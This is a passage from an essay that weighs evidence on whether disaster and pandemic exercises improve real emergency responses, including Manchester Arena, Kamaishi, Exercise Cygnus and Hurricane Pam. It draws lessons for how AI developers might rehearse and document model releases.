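Another trial suggests that simple aids can compete with practice. It divided 292 paramedics into four groups, which received a lecture on triage, a memory aid, both or neither. Accuracy improved in all three groups that received something, but it improved most in the two with the memory aid. Similarly, a good checklist or a template for agreements with outside testers might help AI developers preserve more from one release to the next than the memories of the staff who were there.

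Randomised trials also favour organised courses. *Effectiveness of a Structured Disaster Management Training Program on Nurses' Disaster Readiness* (2024) reports that a two-day course improved hospital nurses' readiness for disasters. However, these trials tested courses rather than exercises. They mainly measured what individuals learned, not whether a hospital or company could decide who is in charge and get its departments to work together.

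The closest evidence on that comes from a small study without a control group. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* (2022), four Swiss hospital pharmacies each held two exercises at least four months apart. On average, they completed 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second. The time they took to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing plan.

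Other changes at the hospitals and practice at being assessed could each explain part of this result. WHO says that most kinds of exercise need a plan, which casts doubt on the GPT-2 release as a rehearsal, because OpenAI began it without a settled one. But the Swiss pharmacies seem to have benefited largely because the first exercise made them write a plan, so practice before a plan exists may be worthwhile if somebody then writes one.

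People can also improve and still fall well short of competence. *What a disaster* (2006) studied one hospital exercise and the teaching that went with it. Staff knew little beforehand and significantly more afterwards, but their knowledge was still "suboptimal".

How quickly such gains fade is especially important for release drills, because years may pass before a developer needs what it practised. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of training for disasters involving children. Six of these tracked participants for up to six months. The table shows the four that retested participants some months after the training and reported how many completed the study.

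| What researchers measured | Last follow-up | Result | Completed the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of triage in simulations | 6 months | 10% improvement retained | 77% |
| Steps completed in putting on protective equipment | 3 months | 49% above the starting level | 63% |
| Score on a triage quiz | 4 months | 73%, up from 49% before training | 33% |
| Doctors' rating of their own knowledge | 6 months | 7.0 out of 10, against a target of 8 | 79% |

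Some skills changed within half a year, but they did not collapse. In the first of these studies, emergency medical technicians kept improving until they matched the paramedics, while paramedics and students slipped slightly.

Drop-outs may have made the results look better than they were. Only 14 of the 42 people in the quiz study came back after four months, and they may have been the keenest. If the other 28 had slipped back to the starting average of 49%, the whole group would have averaged about 57%, not the 73% averaged by those who returned. Drop-outs probably mattered less in the study of protective equipment, where the people who returned had not scored significantly differently from those who didn't. Baxter and colleagues rated the overall risk of bias in the 17 studies as high to very high.

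Frequent short practice may help prevent fading. In another of the six studies, emergency staff held weekly drills averaging seven minutes. Over 26 weeks they carried out more of the critical actions but did not get faster. Outside checks may help over longer periods. *Maintaining Preparedness to Severe Though Infrequent Threats* (2020) covers 23 hospitals where evaluators assessed readiness for a chemical emergency at least five times in a decade. The hospitals' average scores for equipment and knowledge were very high. Because all of the hospitals were evaluated repeatedly, the study cannot show how far their readiness would have declined without the evaluations.

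Six months is short compared with the roughly seven years between OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. Few companies keep the same release team that long. The medical evidence suggests that the benefits of one drill are unlikely to last without repetition or written procedures, but it is not direct evidence about a gap that long.

### Preparedness and Covid-19 deaths

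Unlike hospital studies, research on Covid-19 could draw on an emergency that struck nearly every country within a few months. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had already published a measure of preparedness, the Global Health Security Index. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on broader conditions such as the effectiveness of their governments.

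In one of the first comparisons, countries that looked better prepared had somewhat more Covid-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, between countries' index scores and their Covid-19 deaths per million people by July 2020. Effective preparation should have produced a negative correlation. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022), most published attempts to check the index against the pandemic concluded that it had failed its first real test.

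Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries are better at counting their dead. Countries with weak testing often missed so many Covid-19 deaths that the true number was 50 or 100 times the official one. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, which the virus hit hardest, and the epidemic reached many of them early. The result also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the United Kingdom and the major European Union countries and found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021.

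Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected Covid-19 deaths for undercounting and age across 183 countries. To correct for undercounting, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number, which do not depend on anyone diagnosing Covid-19. To correct for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at the American rate.

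A made-up example shows why the second step matters. Suppose the reference rate is 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 20 per 1,000 people over 65. A young country with 9 million people under 65 and 1 million over 65 would have 29,000 expected deaths. An old country with 7 million and 3 million would have 67,000. If each had 29,000 excess deaths, the young country's ratio would be 1.0 and the old country's 0.43, so the old country did much better even though the totals are the same.

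Before the age correction, the correlation between excess deaths and the index was 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. After it, the correlation was −0.39, and the link remained when Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income. A later analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), shows a similar shift. Better-prepared countries reported slightly more deaths, but this difference disappeared after correcting for missing deaths. After correcting for age as well, better-prepared countries had fewer deaths.

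The 2023 result warrants caution. It appeared with one set of excess-death estimates but not with those from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. Two of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, had helped write the index they were testing. The United States had the highest score, yet 62 countries had lower mortality ratios, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*.

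Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute what the link means, concluding in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* that the index mostly indicates how wealthy and well-governed a country is. They studied 59 countries and, like Ledesma and colleagues, found that those with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But rich countries scored about ten points higher on average than emerging economies and also had lower excess mortality. Within each group, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant.

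The 2026 paper shows that the national figures have the same weakness as the comparison between hospitals, because the countries that prepare most differ in many other ways. It does not show that preparedness is useless. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect, and the sample leaned towards richer countries. Ledesma and colleagues had already allowed for income, though in a different way.

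Neither paper contains much about exercises. The index includes an indicator for whether countries exercise their response plans, but Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.12 between this indicator and mortality, which could easily be chance. The correlation was −0.27 for emergency planning and −0.60 for government effectiveness. The weak correlation for exercises doesn't prove that they fail, since the index relies on public information and a badly run exercise can look like a good one on paper. Still, citing the Covid-19 studies as evidence for rehearsal means relying on the parts of the index that have little to do with it.

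### Why the evidence is so thin

Much of the evidence consists of participants' opinions, which organisers often collect before anyone has had a chance to use what they learned. Dausey and Moore asked participants to fill in an evaluation form before leaving the room. In each exercise where they asked, at least 82% of respondents said they would use what they had learned. Only 50% to 77% agreed that the exercise had identified important gaps, although finding gaps is a main purpose of exercises. Dausey and Moore suggest that people in some countries may have been uncomfortable pointing out weaknesses in their government's preparations. Employees assessing their own company's release process could easily feel the same.

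The people who organise exercises often evaluate them too. Dausey and Moore helped design their exercises, ran them and then judged their value. They were open about this and published the unflattering ratings, but an organiser who has spent months on an exercise has a reason to think it worked. Many exercises get no proper evaluation. In *A national study of in-hospital preparedness for Mass Casualty Incidents and disasters* (2025), only 41 of 97 respondents reported a structured evaluation after exercises. Ledbury and colleagues also knew of annual exercises that had never appeared in a journal, and they suspect that large and elaborate ones are more likely to be published.

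Emergencies are also rare, a problem that better questionnaires would not solve. If a typical hospital faced a mass-casualty incident once every 50 years, researchers would need to follow 1,000 hospitals for a year to see about 20 of them respond to one. Those incidents might include bombings, train crashes and fires, with different numbers of victims and different injuries, so it would still be hard to tell what difference an exercise had made. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a comparison on that scale will never be possible for them. The evidence on whether their rehearsals work will have to come from close study of individual cases.

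## Emergencies that struck soon after an exercise

The Manchester Arena bombing suits such close study because one attack tested several institutions that had all rehearsed for something like it. At 10.31 pm on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber blew himself up in the City Room, a foyer that people were passing through as they left an Ariana Grande concert. He killed 22 people, and more than 100 of the injured needed hospital treatment. Hospital staff thought their response had gone well and that recent practice had helped. The police, fire and ambulance services had practised too, but only a few paramedics ever reached the foyer, where badly wounded people lay waiting for them.

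### What the hospitals had practised

In early 2017, health planners in Greater Manchester were working on a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals after a major attack. It set in advance the number and severity of casualties each hospital would take, so ambulance controllers would not have to call hospitals to find beds.

Staff practised the plan twice in March. In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, 108 people talked through two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff responded in real time to a simulated bombing and gun attack at Manchester Airport with 187 casualties, using the Emergo system of whiteboards and paper patients.

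The real bomb exploded less than eight weeks after Socrates, while planners were still refining the plan. The people in charge used the plan anyway. Skryabina and colleagues interviewed 21 responders, one of whom said that nobody would have decided to use it without the confidence gained from Socrates.

Other interviewees traced smaller changes to the exercises. Staff had found and fixed a problem with the blood supply. One person had learned to leave space in the operating theatres for patients with head injuries, and said, "I behaved differently that night". These accounts are evidence of changed behaviour, the third level of the Kirkpatrick scale.

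Skryabina and colleagues also ran an online survey between August and December 2017. Of the 86 people who answered, 79 had responded to the Manchester bombing. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise, three of them in London. Of the Socrates participants, 86% said the exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 38% of the Elsa participants.

That gap is only weak evidence in favour of operations-based exercises, because it rests on very few people. The percentages are 24 out of 28 and 5 out of 13, and eight people are counted in both groups because they attended both exercises. Only five respondents had been to Elsa alone. Elsa was also mainly an exercise for commanders, whereas most respondents had hands-on roles that night.

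Skryabina and colleagues conclude that they have "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. "Objective" is the wrong word, because the survey and interviews consist of what staff said about themselves and their employers months later. The study did not compare deaths, waiting times or medical records. Even the staff's own ratings give the claim only limited support:

| | Took part in an exercise | Did not |
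|---|---|---|
| Rating of own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Rating of own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Rating of organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Rating of organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Said they followed the major incident plan | 79% | 79% |

The survey compared the two groups on 18 such measures of training, performance, communication and resources, and found a statistically significant difference only in how people rated their own training. That difference is probably real, even with 18 comparisons, because chance would produce one so large only about once in 1,000. But the exercises were meant to improve performance, and people who had taken part did not rate their performance significantly higher.

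The exercises may still have helped. Both groups worked under the same plan, often side by side, and one interviewee's colleagues had been glad to have somebody there who knew what to do. If the benefits of practice spread to colleagues, a comparison between individuals will miss this effect. A better test would compare hospitals that had held exercises with hospitals that had not.

The study may also be too favourable to the exercises. Staff chose whether to answer the survey, and those who valued the exercises may have been more likely to respond. Three of the five researchers worked for the emergency response department of Public Health England, an agency that had helped test the plan, although they were not on the teams that delivered the exercises. The most specific evidence, such as the repair to the blood supply, is therefore the most believable, because someone could in principle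 check it against hospital records.

The timing was also unusually favorable. One responder panicked for a couple of minutes, then found an action card (a written list of tasks), set up the control room and "worked like clockwork". The responder did not know whether it would have gone as well six months after the exercise.

### What the police had practised

Greater Manchester Police held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing, according to *A Litany of Failure*, a magazine article on the public inquiry's report. One of them, Exercise Winchester Accord, took place in May 2016 at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre, and simulated an attack by suicide bombers and gunmen.

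In Winchester Accord, the force duty officer, the inspector who runs the first stage of a police response, had too much to do. A fire service manager told the inquiry that fire and ambulance crews were expecting the officer to call them, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack*. The attempt to work together broke down, causing a delay that ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021) puts at 90 minutes and a Sky News story reposted in Counter-IED Report's *Manchester Arena inquiry* puts at more than two hours.

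Much the same thing happened in a real attack a year later. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* (2022) reports the findings of the inquiry's chair, Sir John Saunders. After false reports of gunshots, the duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, correctly declared Operation Plato, the standing plan for an attack by armed terrorists on the move, but he did not tell the fire and ambulance services. Within 26 minutes of the explosion, he was struggling to perform all his roles and was hard to reach by phone. Fire crews took about two hours to arrive.

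The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) reports that only one paramedic was in the City Room for the first 44 minutes, and two more came later. Armed officers quickly established that there were no gunmen in the room. The police commander there thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection, but nobody asked him. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables. According to *A Litany of Failure*, the inquiry found that John Atkinson, who died, could have survived his injuries with earlier treatment.

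Sexton disputed part of this account. He told the inquiry that he had deliberately kept the Plato declaration from the other services because he feared they would hold back the people the wounded needed. Saunders concluded instead that Sexton had overlooked the task because he was overburdened. The disagreement affects what can be learned from the case about rehearsal, because more staff in the control room would have helped an officer who forgot to make a call, but not one who had decided against making it.

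The force had a year to correct the fault, but the design of the exercise gave it an excuse not to. Winchester Accord also tested whether the duty officer could work from police headquarters instead of the usual control room. According to *A Litany of Failure*, the police blamed the overload on the change of room and did not accept that it could happen wherever the officer worked. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it tried out a new testing partner and a shorter timetable in a single release, because managers could blame any problem on whichever change they already disliked.

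The police received other warnings. The Independent reported that an exercise in July 2016 had simulated an attack in the City Room. About six months before the bombing, a police inspectorate official told an assistant chief constable that the duty officer might become overburdened after an Operation Plato declaration, and that the force urgently needed to act. But by May 2017, the force had three different Plato plans, and officers in vital roles disagreed about which one to follow. It had also lost roughly a quarter of its officers and budget, and the cuts had been especially hard on the team that wrote the plans.

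Other organisations' exercises missed gaps because someone essential did not take part. The fire service repeatedly left its control room, North West Fire Control, out of exercises, and so missed chances to find weaknesses in how the three emergency services communicated. AI companies could easily make a similar mistake. A developer that rehearses a release with only its own staff and a few friendly evaluators will not discover that the maintainers of a vulnerable program have no one on duty at weekends.

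Saunders concluded that debriefings had sometimes missed necessary changes, and that organisations had sometimes failed to fix problems they knew about. Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the duty officer's workload. More than nine months after the bombing, senior officers still had not realised that Sexton never passed on the Plato declaration. The chief constable told Lord Kerslake, who was conducting an earlier review, that the force could show Sexton had done so. He was repeating in good faith what others had told him, so an after-action report can be wrong on a crucial point even when senior leaders are honest.

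Exercises did eventually help to solve the problem. According to a timeline from the Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service, its duty liaison officer began working beside the force duty officer at police headquarters in March 2020, nearly three years after the bombing, partly because of exercises involving several services.

### How hindsight affects the comparison

Manchester's hospitals had some advantages over its police, so it would be too simple to conclude that the hospitals learned from practice and the police did not. The hospitals had practised within the previous two months, and individual departments could fix many of the faults they found. Skryabina and colleagues saw clear signs of this single-loop learning, but much less double-loop learning, in which an organisation changes its underlying policies or assumptions. Reducing the force duty officer's workload would have required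 senior managers to reorganise the control room, perhaps at considerable cost, while the force was shrinking.

But the evidence about the two groups also comes from very different investigations. Skryabina and colleagues asked volunteers which parts of the exercises and training had helped, while lawyers at the Manchester Arena Inquiry questioned witnesses in public to determine what had gone wrong. A survey of willing police officers might have found many exercises that helped, and a public inquiry into the hospitals' preparations might have found warnings that managers had ignored.

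Hindsight makes the police's record look worse in another way. Suppose each of their 100 exercises exposed five faults and they corrected 90% of them. Fifty faults would remain. After a disaster, investigators would find some of these in the files and reasonably ask why nobody had acted, but they would have little reason to count the 450 that the police had fixed. An ignored warning therefore shows that an organisation failed to learn one thing, but it is weak evidence of how much the organisation usually learns.

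The inspectorate had singled out the duty officer's workload before the attack and called it urgent, so the criticism of the police does not depend on hindsight alone. A warning given in advance is much better evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards.

These cases are most useful for showing how practice helps or fails to help. Hospital staff fixed a problem with the blood supply that an exercise had exposed, and the fix helped on the night of the emergency. The police exercise showed that one officer was overloaded, but managers explained the problem away and it recurred in the emergency. Tracing one fault from an exercise to an emergency can be more convincing than averaging many people's opinions, but it doesn't show how often exercises help or fail to help.

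### Kamaishi, and learning the wrong response

On 11 March 2011, a huge earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into Kamaishi, a city of about 40,000 people. Only 5 of the city's roughly 2,900 primary and junior high school pupils died, and none of the five was at school that day, according to *Preparedness education and drills save lives* (2011), a short text that cites the World Bank's disaster-reduction programme. People began to call this the "Kamaishi Miracle".

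The best-known escape was in the district of Unosumai, where the tsunami destroyed a primary school and a junior high school. The Government of Japan (2020) states that all 570 pupils got away by running 1.6 kilometres to the hills in half an hour. In an account it published, a survivor recalls thinking that a tsunami would soon follow the shaking, and says that "my body reacted" because of routine drills.

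Researchers broadly support this story. Ohsumi, Dohi and Hazarika (2019), in *Damage Related to the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake in and Around Kamaishi City*, note that the pupils started to evacuate quickly, whereas many others could not or did not. Katada and Kanai (2016), in *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity*, attribute the children's survival to what they had learned in disaster education. Katada had helped develop that education, so he was partly judging his own work.

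The difference between pupils and everyone else is too large to dismiss. Iwate Prefecture reported 994 dead and 152 missing in Kamaishi, or nearly 3% of the population. If pupils had died at the same rate, the city would have lost about 83 of them. But the drills may not have been the main thing that protected them. The earthquake struck on a Friday afternoon, when many pupils were still at school, with teachers to lead them and classmates to follow. They were also young and fit, while some adults were caring for elderly relatives or could not walk far themselves. A fairer comparison would be with pupils in nearby towns that had the same kind of coast and the same warning time but fewer drills.

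The word "miracle" has drawn attention away from the rest of a city that lost more than 1,100 people. It also obscures a disagreement about what saved the pupils. The survivor on the government's website describes a reaction that drills had made automatic. Katada and Kanai argue that existing disaster education has deficiencies, and they want to teach an attitude that emphasizes children's independence. If habit saved the pupils, schools should repeat the same evacuation until everyone does it without thinking, but if independence did, they should change the exercise often and sometimes block the usual route.

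Unosumai's disaster prevention centre was not an official tsunami refuge, but residents had reportedly gone there in evacuation drills. Many went there again when the tsunami came on 11 March, and well over 100 reportedly died. If those reports are right, residents remembered what they had practised and did it promptly under extreme stress, but they had practised going to a building that could not protect them.

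At the centre, the first three of the four links between a release drill and a better outcome held, but the fourth failed because the outcome was probably worse than if people had run uphill. The problem extended beyond this one building. Before 2011, Japanese hazard maps sometimes underestimated how high a tsunami could reach, while yearly drills taught residents to walk from their homes to designated shelters. Drills that relied on these underestimates trained residents to act on them.

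An AI company can also practise the wrong response if it rehearses whatever is easiest. Switching off customers' access to a model is a convenient drill because it is simple, quick and reversible. Staff who have done it many times may do it first in a real emergency, even if the problem is a copy of the model running internally for the company's own researchers. Varying the drills, and including some in which the usual response does not work, would help staff learn to check what kind of emergency they are facing.

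Kamaishi and Manchester are also unrepresentative because they became well known for what happened after the exercises. The Kamaishi schools are famous because their pupils survived, and few people outside the police would have heard of Winchester Accord if a bombing had not followed it. Many other schools hold drills but never face a tsunami, and many police forces hold exercises that nobody has reason to examine. A collection of only memorable cases would be mostly triumphs and scandals, and would leave out the exercises that made little or no difference.

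AI developers could make their own cases easier to judge by publishing a dated list of the faults they found in each release drill. They could say which faults they intended to fix and by when, and later report what they had done. If a dangerous model then caused an emergency, investigators could count both the faults that developers had corrected and those that came back. Investigators could also learn from drills that were not followed by an emergency.

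## National exercises whose lessons were not acted on

Greater Manchester Police had a year to fix the fault that Winchester Accord exposed. The British government had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus, its main pandemic rehearsal, and Covid-19, but left most of the work unfinished. The fullest account comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel people to testify and hand over documents. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded in *Module 1* (2024) that the country was "ill prepared", although in 2019 many people at home and abroad had thought it among the best prepared in the world.

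### What Alice and Cygnus tested

In January 2016 Davies, then England's chief medical officer, invited health officials to Exercise Alice, a one-day tabletop exercise (Davies, 2016). South Korea had recently had an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, and she wanted to know how the English health system would cope with one. The scenario began with three patients and ended with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people, and debated whether England should force exposed people to isolate or only ask them to. They left with 12 actions to complete, including a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak, a plan for expanding laboratory testing, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

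Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) reports that participants thought the exercise gave assurance that health organisations were prepared for an incident of this type. That is a good result on the lowest level of the Kirkpatrick scale, which measures participants' reactions, but it is odd given that the exercise had just identified 12 actions still to be taken.

Cygnus, a three-day command-post exercise in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, the devolved governments, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. The exercise was built around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. It began in the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered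 a vaccine but did not yet have it.

Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published version of the exercise report, concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. It set out 22 lessons under four headings: the government needed an overall plan for the response, emergency laws drafted in advance, a better understanding of how the public would react, and ways to expand services that would run out of capacity. Some existing plans referred to organisations that had since closed. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could look after them.

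Local organisations also relied on their staff's memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which were fading as people left. Swine flu was mild for most patients. A 2010 review praised the response but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner, and Hallett thinks the episode lulled governments into "a false sense of security". Swine flu is perhaps the closest public-health equivalent of a low-stakes AI release, because it gave people real experience of responding to a threat but never tested their limits.

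Many of the problems were old. Hallett's list of exercises shows how often similar ones had come up:

| Exercise | Disease | Some of the problems it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, England and Wales, 2003 | SARS, another coronavirus disease | Contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity, care homes |
| Winter Willow, UK-wide, 2007 | Influenza | Supplies of masks and antibiotics, help for vulnerable people |
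| Taliesin, Wales, 2009 | Influenza | Social care, excess deaths, schools |
| Cygnus, Wales, 2014 | Influenza | Care homes' emergency plans |
| Silver Swan, Scotland, 2016 | Influenza | Extra staff, mortuary space, protective equipment |
| Cygnus, UK-wide, 2016 | Influenza | Capacity in hospitals and social care, excess deaths |

The lesson about spare capacity could recur even if people had acted on it between exercises, since a health service can always have more. But care homes appear in the first row and again 11 years later, and social care was still among the unfinished work when Covid-19 arrived.

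### What happened to the lessons

The Department of Health had commissioned Alice, so it was responsible for assigning the 12 actions, but it never did. Its most senior official told the inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of them but had not completed them all. The unfinished ones included the paper on South Korea and the plan for quarantine. OpenAI's report on GPT-2 also didn't assign anyone to carry out its recommendations.

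The follow-up to Cygnus started better. In February 2017 a cabinet committee discussed pandemic flu, which Theresa May, the prime minister, described as the greatest risk the country faced. A month later the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board and gave it a programme of work to finish by early 2018. But by August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies was warning that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources. In April 2018, after the deadline, two ministers told colleagues that there was "more to do" and promised another update in early 2019.

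Then preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took priority. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that managed emergencies, paused all but a few essential activities in January 2019. The readiness board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Scotland's equivalent stopped meeting for about seven months, and Northern Ireland suspended its work on expanding health and social care.

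By January 2020 the programme was two years late. The cabinet committee had not met since February 2017, and Hallett describes it as effectively abolished. Officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some of the planning for excess deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in health and social care, or updated the 2011 national influenza strategy.

Hallett concludes that the programme would have missed its deadline even without Brexit. The warning about resources and the missed deadline both came before the worst of the Brexit disruption. Moving staff to the latest crisis was also normal. One official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities, and the Ebola outbreak in West Africa had already delayed Cygnus. A plan that depends on several quiet years is therefore unrealistic. The same is true at an AI company,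 where the people who would fix the faults found in one release are usually needed for the next.

The board may even have done some harm by giving false reassurance. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had been reassured because there was "a resourced structure" to deal with the findings of Cygnus. Within months, the board had stopped meeting. Hallett complains more generally that officials created processes for solving problems but did not solve the problems.

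It was hard for outsiders to notice that many of the lessons had not been fully acted on. *Annex A*, the public account from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), stated that the government had accepted all of the recommendations and taken forward actions on all 22. An internal progress table, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published and Hallett dates to June 2020, listed eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. Both accounts can be true, because a department can take an action forward without finishing it.

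Even the internal table is a poor guide to which lessons were acted on. Officials marked the lesson on extra hospital capacity as complete after approving two briefing papers, although the health service was still writing the guidance for its staff. Hallett counts this lesson as incomplete. Officials marked the strategy for antiviral drugs as ongoing partly because they review it continually, so it could never be complete. If AI developers publish lists of the faults they find in release drills, they should also say in advance what would count as fixing each one.

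Secrecy made matters worse. Only 8 of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus, and the association that represents English councils did not see the conclusions until 2020, when another body's lawsuit forced their release. It did not learn about Alice until 2022. Officials had refused freedom of information requests for the Cygnus report, even though their lawyers saw a 50% to 70% chance that a tribunal would overrule them, according to a briefing released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

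### Whether the lessons would have been enough

Hallett believes that the United Kingdom would have been "far better prepared" for Covid-19 if it had acted on the lessons of past exercises and had also had the more demanding system of exercises that she recommends. She does not claim that acting on the 22 lessons of Cygnus would have been enough by itself.

They probably would not have been, because no exercise in any of the four UK nations simulated an epidemic or pandemic of a new disease other than influenza. Nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Cygnus began in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic, too late to practise stopping the virus from spreading. Alice covered isolation, but for an outbreak of 50 cases. Hallett criticises officials for never considering the two exercises together and asking how to slow a new disease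 that could cause a pandemic.

If the government had completed everything on the Cygnus list, it would have had a current strategy, better plans for hospitals, care homes and mortuaries, and a clearer idea of who did what, but it would still have had to build a testing system from scratch. The Alice list was more relevant, but much of it called for documents. The health department accepted in September 2020 that understanding the Asian response better might have let it start building testing systems earlier. The head of the councils' association said that knowing quarantine might be important would have changed local planning. These are real benefits, but they would not have provided a working laboratory network.

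South Korea and Taiwan had such systems, but built them after real outbreaks. MERS led South Korea to add isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories, and Taiwan had learned from SARS. The United Kingdom had one confirmed case of SARS and no deaths. The comparison is good evidence that the capacity is worth having, but it suggests that frightening emergencies are more likely than exercises to persuade governments to pay for it.

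The blind spot also came partly from a failure to follow up. At the meeting in February 2017, ministers agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at "more radical measures" against transmission. All three were missing from the board's work plan two months later. The health department had also begun studying how East Asian countries used quarantine, then paused the work because it had other priorities. Officials kept the single-loop repairs to existing flu plans and dropped the double-loop questions, which were harder to write down as tasks.

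### Two American exercises

In July 2004 FEMA, the American emergency agency, brought federal, state and local officials together in Louisiana to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. It had winds of 120 miles an hour, sent water over the levees into New Orleans and destroyed more than 500,000 buildings. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. The House committee that investigated the disaster concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that officials had only partly implemented the lessons of Pam. Lack of money had delayed follow-up workshops, and the resulting plan was still unfinished when Katrina struck. Many residents had no car, and neither the city nor the state had firm arrangements to evacuate them before the storm.

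Pam matched its emergency more closely than Cygnus did, since it simulated the right city and the right kind of disaster, but its follow-up was weak. More than a million people left the region before Katrina, and traffic moved far better than it had the previous year. At least some of that improvement came from Hurricane Ivan rather than Pam, because Louisiana redesigned its evacuation routes after Ivan caused traffic jams in September 2004.

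Crimson Contagion, which the US health department ran between January and August 2019, simulated an outbreak of an influenza virus that travellers brought back from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. The department's after-action report, dated January 2020, described three problems that recurred within weeks: confusion about which agency was in charge, states that did not know how to request supplies, and a country that could not quickly make enough protective equipment.

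This case is better evidence that the exercise identified the right faults than that officials ignored them. Only about four months passed between the end of the exercise and the first reports of Covid-19, which was too little time for anyone to build mask factories. Like Cygnus, the exercise also assumed influenza, so even a perfect response to its findings would not have addressed some of the most important problems of 2020.

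### Exercises that changed something

Supporters of exercises can point to Dark Winter, a two-day simulation of a smallpox attack on the United States in June 2001. Former officials and politicians playing the president and the National Security Council had only about 12 million doses of vaccine and soon ran short. One of the organisers' aims was to get political leaders to take biological weapons seriously. Sam Nunn, the former senator who had played the president, testified to Congress about the exercise the next month. By the end of the year, the government had ordered enough vaccine for every American.

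The terrorist attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came between Dark Winter and the main vaccine order, and the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before the exercise. Dark Winter probably helped by giving officials a vivid picture of what a shortage would mean, but it would be hard to show that they would have bought less vaccine without it.

Cygnus itself is a better-documented example, and a clear case of transfer even though officials had planned for a different disease. One of its main conclusions was that the government should prepare emergency legislation. Officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill covering all four nations, which became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the progress table. Hallett also lists the draft bill among the work the board completed.

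The same table attributes smaller changes to Cygnus. The government reviewed its standby research contracts and expanded three of them to cover other dangerous diseases. It also set up a group to advise on moral and ethical questions, and the prison service wrote plans that it used in the early stages of Covid-19. The people who reported these successes had a stake in them, but most of the claims are specific enough to check.

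The completed items were tasks like drafting a bill or amending a contract, which a small team can do without much money or anyone else's permission. Expanding social care would have required many organisations to spend heavily for years on a service that already struggled in normal times. If AI developers follow the same pattern, release drills will produce better templates and clearer documents much sooner than they produce changes that use computing power or delay a launch.

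The preparations for a no-deal Brexit also helped somewhat in the pandemic. Ministers told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 staff it could redeploy, had larger stocks of critical medicines and understood its supply chains better. One of them, Oliver Dowden, said the work had made the country "match fit", but he had reason to emphasise the benefits because he had been a minister in the department that paused the pandemic work. Still, extra staff and supplies are useful in more kinds of emergency than a detailed plan for influenza.

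### Exercise Pegasus and the new deadlines

Hallett recommended that the four governments hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves over several years. She also wanted outside experts to challenge the design. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for governments to publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The plan should name who will take each step. Governments should also keep all such documents in a single online archive.

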